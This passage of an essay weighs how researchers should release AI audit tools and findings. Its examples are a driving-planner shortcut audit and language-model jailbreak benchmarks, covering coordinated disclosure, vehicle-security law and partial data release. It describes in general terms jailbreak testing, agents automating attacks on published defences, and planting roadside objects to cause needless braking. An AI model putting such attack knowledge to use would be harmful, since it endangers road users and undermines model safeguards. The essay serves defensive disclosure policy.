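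Some of the defences in the benchmark already had published attacks, and Carlini and colleagues gave the agent the papers that explained how to break them. Its success rate did not improve significantly. Giving it the paper on the defence itself did not help either, and sometimes made it do worse, mostly because the agent got stuck on the code before the explanation became useful. For these agents, working code mattered far more than the written account. A more capable agent might get past the code and make better use of the paper.

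Auditing a planner is a different task, and in one respect easier, because CADET needs no gradients. Guo and colleagues also publish its formulas and thresholds. A current agent could very likely use these to rebuild the audit for a planner such as SparseDrive, so withholding CADET's code would delay a determined attacker only briefly. Agents can also adapt the code to another planner, which used to take some skill.

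Agents move both ends of the Goldilocks zone. They let more people apply a published method, which makes publication riskier, but they also let more people find a weakness without the publication, which makes secrecy less useful. Agents cannot rebuild a company's planner from a paper, so an attacker's agent has nothing to run the audit on as long as the planner's weights stay private. Agents therefore weaken the case for withholding audit code more than the case for protecting the weights and the detailed findings about a fleet.

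Defenders gain the same speed, and companies already have access to their own planners. An agent could audit each new version overnight, propose objects nobody had thought to test and generate training scenes for a repair. *Claudini* argues that researchers should test any new defence for language models against automated attackers before calling it robust. A planner's developer could apply the same standard before an update and keep looking for new shortcuts after each repair, which a fixed benchmark does not do.

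The gains may still be uneven. Agents speed up the search for a shortcut, but they can shorten only part of the repair, which requires the developer to retrain the planner and check it over many hours of driving. If finding a shortcut takes a day and repairing it still takes months, a company will know about more weaknesses than it can remove. Attackers have a slow step too. Without access to the planner, they still have to put real objects beside real roads and wait for the right cars to pass, and faster computers don't shorten that wait.

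## How else can an audit tool and its findings be released?

Guo and colleagues announce a full release of CADET. Researchers could instead keep an audit secret or choose something in between. They can tell the developer first and publish later, publish averages instead of details, keep some test items private, show the full evidence only to selected reviewers, or release a tool that works only on certain targets. Each option withholds something an attacker could use, but outsiders often need the same material to check the results. Researchers can also make separate choices for the method, the code and the findings, since these carry different risks.

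### Telling the developer first

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a weakness to those who can repair it before publishing it, so that attackers don't learn about it from the publication before it is repaired. Delaying publication without this notice achieves little, because nobody uses the time for a repair. During the repair, however, nobody else can check the finding, and a developer who dislikes it may keep asking for more time. Researchers can prevent repeated delays by setting a publication date in advance, but if the repair isn't ready by then, they have to miss the date or publish a weakness that attackers can still exploit.

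Two groups that test language models have given developers such notice. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tested how well models refuse requests for help with weapons, terrorism and crime, and showed their findings and data to the companies concerned before the release. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave developers 14 days' notice. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. All eight models in the benchmark have public weights, so a developer could stop publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

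Two weeks may be enough to look for mistakes in the results, but probably not to retrain a model and check it again. Even a quick fix would not have reached copies that users had already downloaded.

A planner's developer would also need more than two weeks. Researchers could publish a general summary on a fixed date and hold back the objects and their positions until a repaired version has reached the cars. The company then couldn't put off the criticism by delaying the repair, though outsiders would have to take the summary on trust until the details were published.

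### Finding the right recipient

Someone who discovers a flaw in an AI system may not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting such flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. A researcher whose finding affects several developers has to fill in several forms that ask for much the same information in different ways.

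FLARE-AI, the system they propose, replaces these forms with one. It has six required questions and up to 30 fields, depending on the answers. The finished report is machine-readable, and the reporter can download it or send it to any number of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. But every recipient has a copy, so a report sent to more recipients could leak from more places.

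If an audit finds a shortcut in one company's planner, it would make sense to send the details only to that company and perhaps its regulator. Sharing the details widely makes more sense when the planner is public, as SparseDrive is, because anyone may have built on it.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and several security agencies, but no carmaker. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also does not produce the reports that regulators require, so a company could not use it to meet a legal duty.

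### Does a shortcut count as a vulnerability?

A legal duty to report vulnerabilities covers a planner's shortcut only if the shortcut counts as a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability", a term used by security professionals, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define "hazard", the term safety engineers use, the same way. A planner's tendency to brake for mailboxes fits this definition, so it is both a hazard and a vulnerability. The FLARE-AI form therefore includes separate questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it.

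The main international rules on vehicle security are less clear. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets conditions that a carmaker must meet to get a new type of vehicle approved. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a threat as anything that might cause an unwanted incident that leads to harm. A planner's tendency to stop for mailboxes fits the definition of a vulnerability, because someone could put a mailbox beside the road on purpose.

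But the regulation is about cyber security, which it defines as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A person who puts down a mailbox does not touch any component, and the car's cameras work as intended. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors and mentions software bugs as a source of vulnerabilities, but a learned shortcut is neither interference nor a bug. Carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk, so a shortcut could count without being on the list. An approval authority could reasonably decide that the regulation covers shortcuts or that it does not.

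If the authority treats shortcuts as vulnerabilities, the carmaker has to look for them in vehicles already on the road and deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". It must report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year. The authority can demand improvements and, if the response is inadequate, withdraw the certificate that the carmaker needs for new approvals. The reports are not public, so the authority learns about the weakness without attackers learning about it too. However, a yearly report may come long after the discovery, and independent researchers cannot check it. The regulation also applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the United States, where Waymo runs its taxis, has not.

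The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), has much shorter deadlines. According to the European Commission's page on the *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they help develop products covered by the Act. The Act's technical requirements for products don't apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

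Under the Act, the national security team that receives a report normally shares it at once with its counterparts in every country where the product is sold, but in exceptional cases it may delay this for security reasons.

None of this applies to ordinary cars, though. The Act's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), reproduced by Springlex, excludes products covered by Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's safety rules for motor vehicles. A planner in a pavement delivery robot might be covered, since the robot is not a motor vehicle in the usual sense. Even then, according to TechTarget, the reporting duty leaves out routine bugs and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them. A manufacturer that found a shortcut in its own audit would therefore not have to report it unless someone used it in an attack.

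The law therefore leaves most of the decision to the researchers and companies involved. They must also decide what to make public, and language-model researchers have more experience with this than planner researchers.

### What the MLCommons benchmark publishes

Maple and colleagues started with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They submitted each request to the eight models directly and then again after disguising it with known jailbreak techniques. The benchmark's main measure is the difference:

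resilience gap = share of acceptable answers without an attack − share of acceptable answers under attack

Across all models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows how much of the underlying material is public.

| Material | Public | Only for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap; averages over all models for each kind of harm and of attack | Each model's results for each kind of harm and of attack |
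| Attacks | The general categories and how the techniques work in principle | The specific techniques, the finished prompts and the code |
| Scoring | The steps, the criteria and the measured error rates | The models that do the scoring, their instructions and thresholds |
| Records | A description of the procedure | All prompts, answers, human judgements and scores |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the prompts and code. An attacker could use a working prompt instead of writing one, and a developer could train a model to refuse the published prompts without making it any safer against others. They also withhold the details of the automatic scoring so that nobody can tune a model just to score well.

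Averages over several systems still show which kinds of attack work, but they hide which system is most vulnerable to which request. In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues scored 26 models from 0 to 100 for how much harmful help they gave. The average was 42, and the most vulnerable model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 78. An attacker who could pick the most vulnerable model for each prompt would reach 89. Most of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from knowing which model is weakest overall, which MLCommons does publish. Hiding the results for each prompt would deny the attacker at most 11 points in this case, though even a small advantage could matter for the most dangerous requests.

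An attacker could likewise use a public ranking of robotaxi companies by needless braking to choose whose cars to target. This ranking would be less useful to an attacker than the ranking of language models, because the attacker would still have to find an object that triggers the braking.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Researchers who withhold a result can still publish it later, but they cannot take it back once it is public. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the most likely harm. For each kind of harm, they considered how severe and widespread it could be, whether it was reversible, and whether the information also had lawful uses. They also considered how skilled the likely attackers were and whether those attackers lacked information or materials.

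For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models, because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and most potential attackers lack specialised knowledge. They first considered the sexual exploitation of children just as sensitive, but child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that fight it. They now plan to publish those results in a later version, so their policy also considers who could put the information to good use.

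For a planner, these criteria favour protecting the exact objects and positions. A planted mailbox would typically cause a short delay, but the worst realistic outcome is a fatal collision on a fast road. A mailbox costs little and anyone can put one down, so an attacker only needs to learn which object works and where to put it. The audit formula needs less protection, because someone who has it must still get access to a planner.

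### Results without error margins

MLCommons also withholds the detailed results of individual models because it cannot yet say how accurate those results are. A member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and Maple and colleagues adopted this condition.

The small number of requests is part of the problem. Without an attack, each model gave only 24 answers for each kind of harm. If three were unsafe, the measured rate would be 12.5%, but a standard 95% interval would run from about 4% to 31%. Adding attacks helps less than it seems to, because the disguised prompts are all variations on the same 24 requests.

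The automatic scoring causes a larger problem. On a set of answers that people had also judged, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If p is the true share of unsafe answers and these error rates held throughout the benchmark, then

measured share = (1 − 0.164) × p + 0.379 × (1 − p)

The published error rates would give 37.9% even if every answer were safe. The benchmark measured only 18.65% under attack, so its error rates must have been lower, probably because many of its answers were easier to judge. Nobody can therefore correct the published results simply by applying the published error rates. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the absolute rates as precise, and consider the scoring stable enough only to compare models with each other.

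An audit of planners needs margins of error for the same reason. CADET's audit of SparseDrive covers about forty seconds of driving and does not establish how much the plan changes from noise alone. That is enough to demonstrate the method, but researchers who used such an audit to name the company with the worst planner could easily name the wrong one. Margins of error would protect companies and customers from such mistakes but would do little against misuse, because an attacker can test a doubtful finding on a real road.

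### What outsiders can no longer check

Secrecy makes it harder for others to find errors, as happened with the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues had decided not to test any model that they had used to create the attacks. After testing eight models, they noticed that they had used one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, to create an attack. The attack could have suited that model unusually well and made it look less resistant than it is. They reported the mistake and calculated that leaving out the attack would not change the model's grade. Readers could hardly have found the mistake themselves, because the identity of the attacks is secret.

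Vetted access is meant to replace the public scrutiny lost when material is withheld. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the complete records under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. This protects the material from most attackers while letting someone check it for errors. But a member of the consortium is less independent than an outside critic, and whoever grants access can favour friendly reviewers. Even an honest reviewer may miss errors that more readers would find.

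A company that lets someone audit its planner would face the same question. Its own safety team has full access but an interest in a good result. An outside reviewer would be more convincing if the company agreed beforehand to let the reviewer publish a conclusion, even a negative one, without the details. The conferences whose ethics rules call for countermeasures could ask for such an arrangement when researchers want to withhold data.

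### Keeping half of the test private

FORTRESS takes a more open approach. Knight and colleagues report that 500 of its 1,010 harmful prompts are public. Each public prompt comes with a harmless counterpart, to show whether a model refuses too much, and with four to seven yes-or-no questions for scoring the answer. Anyone can read and repeat the public part of the test and disagree with the scoring. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that some of the material could help people misuse language models, but consider publication essential for improving the models' safeguards.

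The private half protects the test, because developers cannot train on prompts they have never seen. It does little to protect the public, since an attacker can use the 500 prompts that are available. The private half could also reveal whether a developer has trained on the public one:

suspicious difference = risk score on private prompts − risk score on public prompts

Each score is an average over about 500 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the two halves are equally difficult, chance alone should rarely produce a difference of more than about six points. If a model did much better on the public half, it would then probably be partly because it had seen the prompts.

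CADET's benchmark could use a simpler method. SpurGen generates its scenes from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same scenes. The organiser of a comparison could publish the generator but keep the seed secret until every group has submitted its auditing tool. Publishing the seed afterwards would let anyone recreate the test exactly. Groups could still tune their tools to the generator's general rules, such as where it usually places mailboxes.

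For real planners, a private set could contain edited street scenes with harmless objects beside the road. The organiser would have to vary the kinds of object as well as their positions. Otherwise, a developer could pass by retraining only on the public kinds.

### A tool with fixed targets

Researchers can also limit what the released tool does. *A Controlled Candidate-Set Benchmark for Offline Satellite-Security Plan Decomposition* (Oliveira, Teske and Matias, 2026) studied whether small language models can plan security tests for satellites. A model receives a goal and eight known attack techniques, and must select the relevant ones and put them in order. The researchers released all 24 cases, the prompts, the models' answers and the scoring. They left out passwords, target coordinates, transmission settings and any software for attacking live systems. They concede that even organising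 publicly known techniques may save an attacker some work.

The release also includes a small program that checks for a known flaw in Erlang/OTP, a software platform. The program can contact only two simulated computers on an internal laboratory network, and a user cannot enter another address or command. If the flaw is present, the program writes a harmless marker. It correctly identified the flawed and repaired versions, and other researchers can repeat the test with the published files.

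This design prevents accidents and stops people who cannot change the program. It barely reduces reproducibility, because the test behind the published result still works. But a programmer can remove the restriction by editing the code. This flaw was already public, so the program reveals little new. The restriction would matter more if the flaw were still secret, but then even the restricted program would reveal how to exploit it.

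Restricting an audit tool to one fixed planner would defeat the main purpose of releasing it. If CADET ran only on the public version of SparseDrive, readers could check the published results, but a carmaker could not audit its own planner without rewriting the tool. Another option is to disclose the type of object and a rough distance but no exact position. It makes more sense to apply this limit to a published report than to the tool. Readers of the report cannot recover the exact position without access to the planner, but an attacker who can run the tool on a planner could restore that output with a small change. Developers also need the exact position to reproduce and repair the fault.

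### A release plan for a planner audit

The table applies these considerations to an audit like CADET's. The ratings and choices are analysis, and no one has tested them.

| Part of the audit | Value to defenders | Value to attackers | Choice and reason (analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | High: any developer can use it, and reviewers can look for blind spots | Low without access to a planner's internals | Publish in full, because nobody can judge an audit without knowing how it works |
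| Synthetic benchmark | Moderate: researchers can compare auditing tools on known shortcuts | Very low: the shortcuts are invented | Publish in full; in a competition, keep the seed secret until all entries are in |
| Code | High, especially for small companies | Low to moderate: it saves work for someone who already has access | Publish a working version, because restrictions would mostly hinder honest users |
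| Findings on an open model | Moderate: researchers can check them, and users of the model can make repairs | Low, unless a company's cars use the model | Tell the model's developers and known commercial users first, then publish with margins of error |
| Findings on a deployed fleet | High for the company; regulators and passengers need only a summary | High: a known object and position require no technical skill | Give the details to the company, its regulator and an outside reviewer; publish a summary on a fixed date |

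The announced release of CADET matches most of this plan. However, Guo and colleagues do not mention telling SparseDrive's developers first, which would have taken little effort. Companies may also find the release inconvenient, because the nuScenes recordings are licensed for non-commercial research. A carmaker auditing its own product would need other recordings.

Guo and colleagues work at research institutes, one of which belongs to the carmaker Geely, but their paper contains no findings on Geely's cars. If a carmaker's own researchers found a shortcut in its fleet, they could tell the responsible engineers the same day. Coordinated disclosure would be easy, but people outside the company might never hear about the problem. The plan therefore also gives the details to a regulator and an outside reviewer. Where the regulator does not treat a shortcut as a vulnerability, the company would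 have to treat it as one voluntarily.

The public summary of a fleet's shortcuts should state how often the cars brake needlessly, how hard they brake, how certain these figures are, and how far the repair has progressed. Researchers should release the summary earlier if attackers are already using the shortcut, because secrecy then offers less protection and other drivers need to know that a car ahead may stop suddenly.

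Once every car has the repaired version, publishing the exact objects and positions would help other researchers. The company should first test similar objects, however, because the repair may not cover them and a detailed report on one object would help an attacker look for others. If similar objects still cause the failure, the company and the reviewers should keep the details private until another repair fixes that too.
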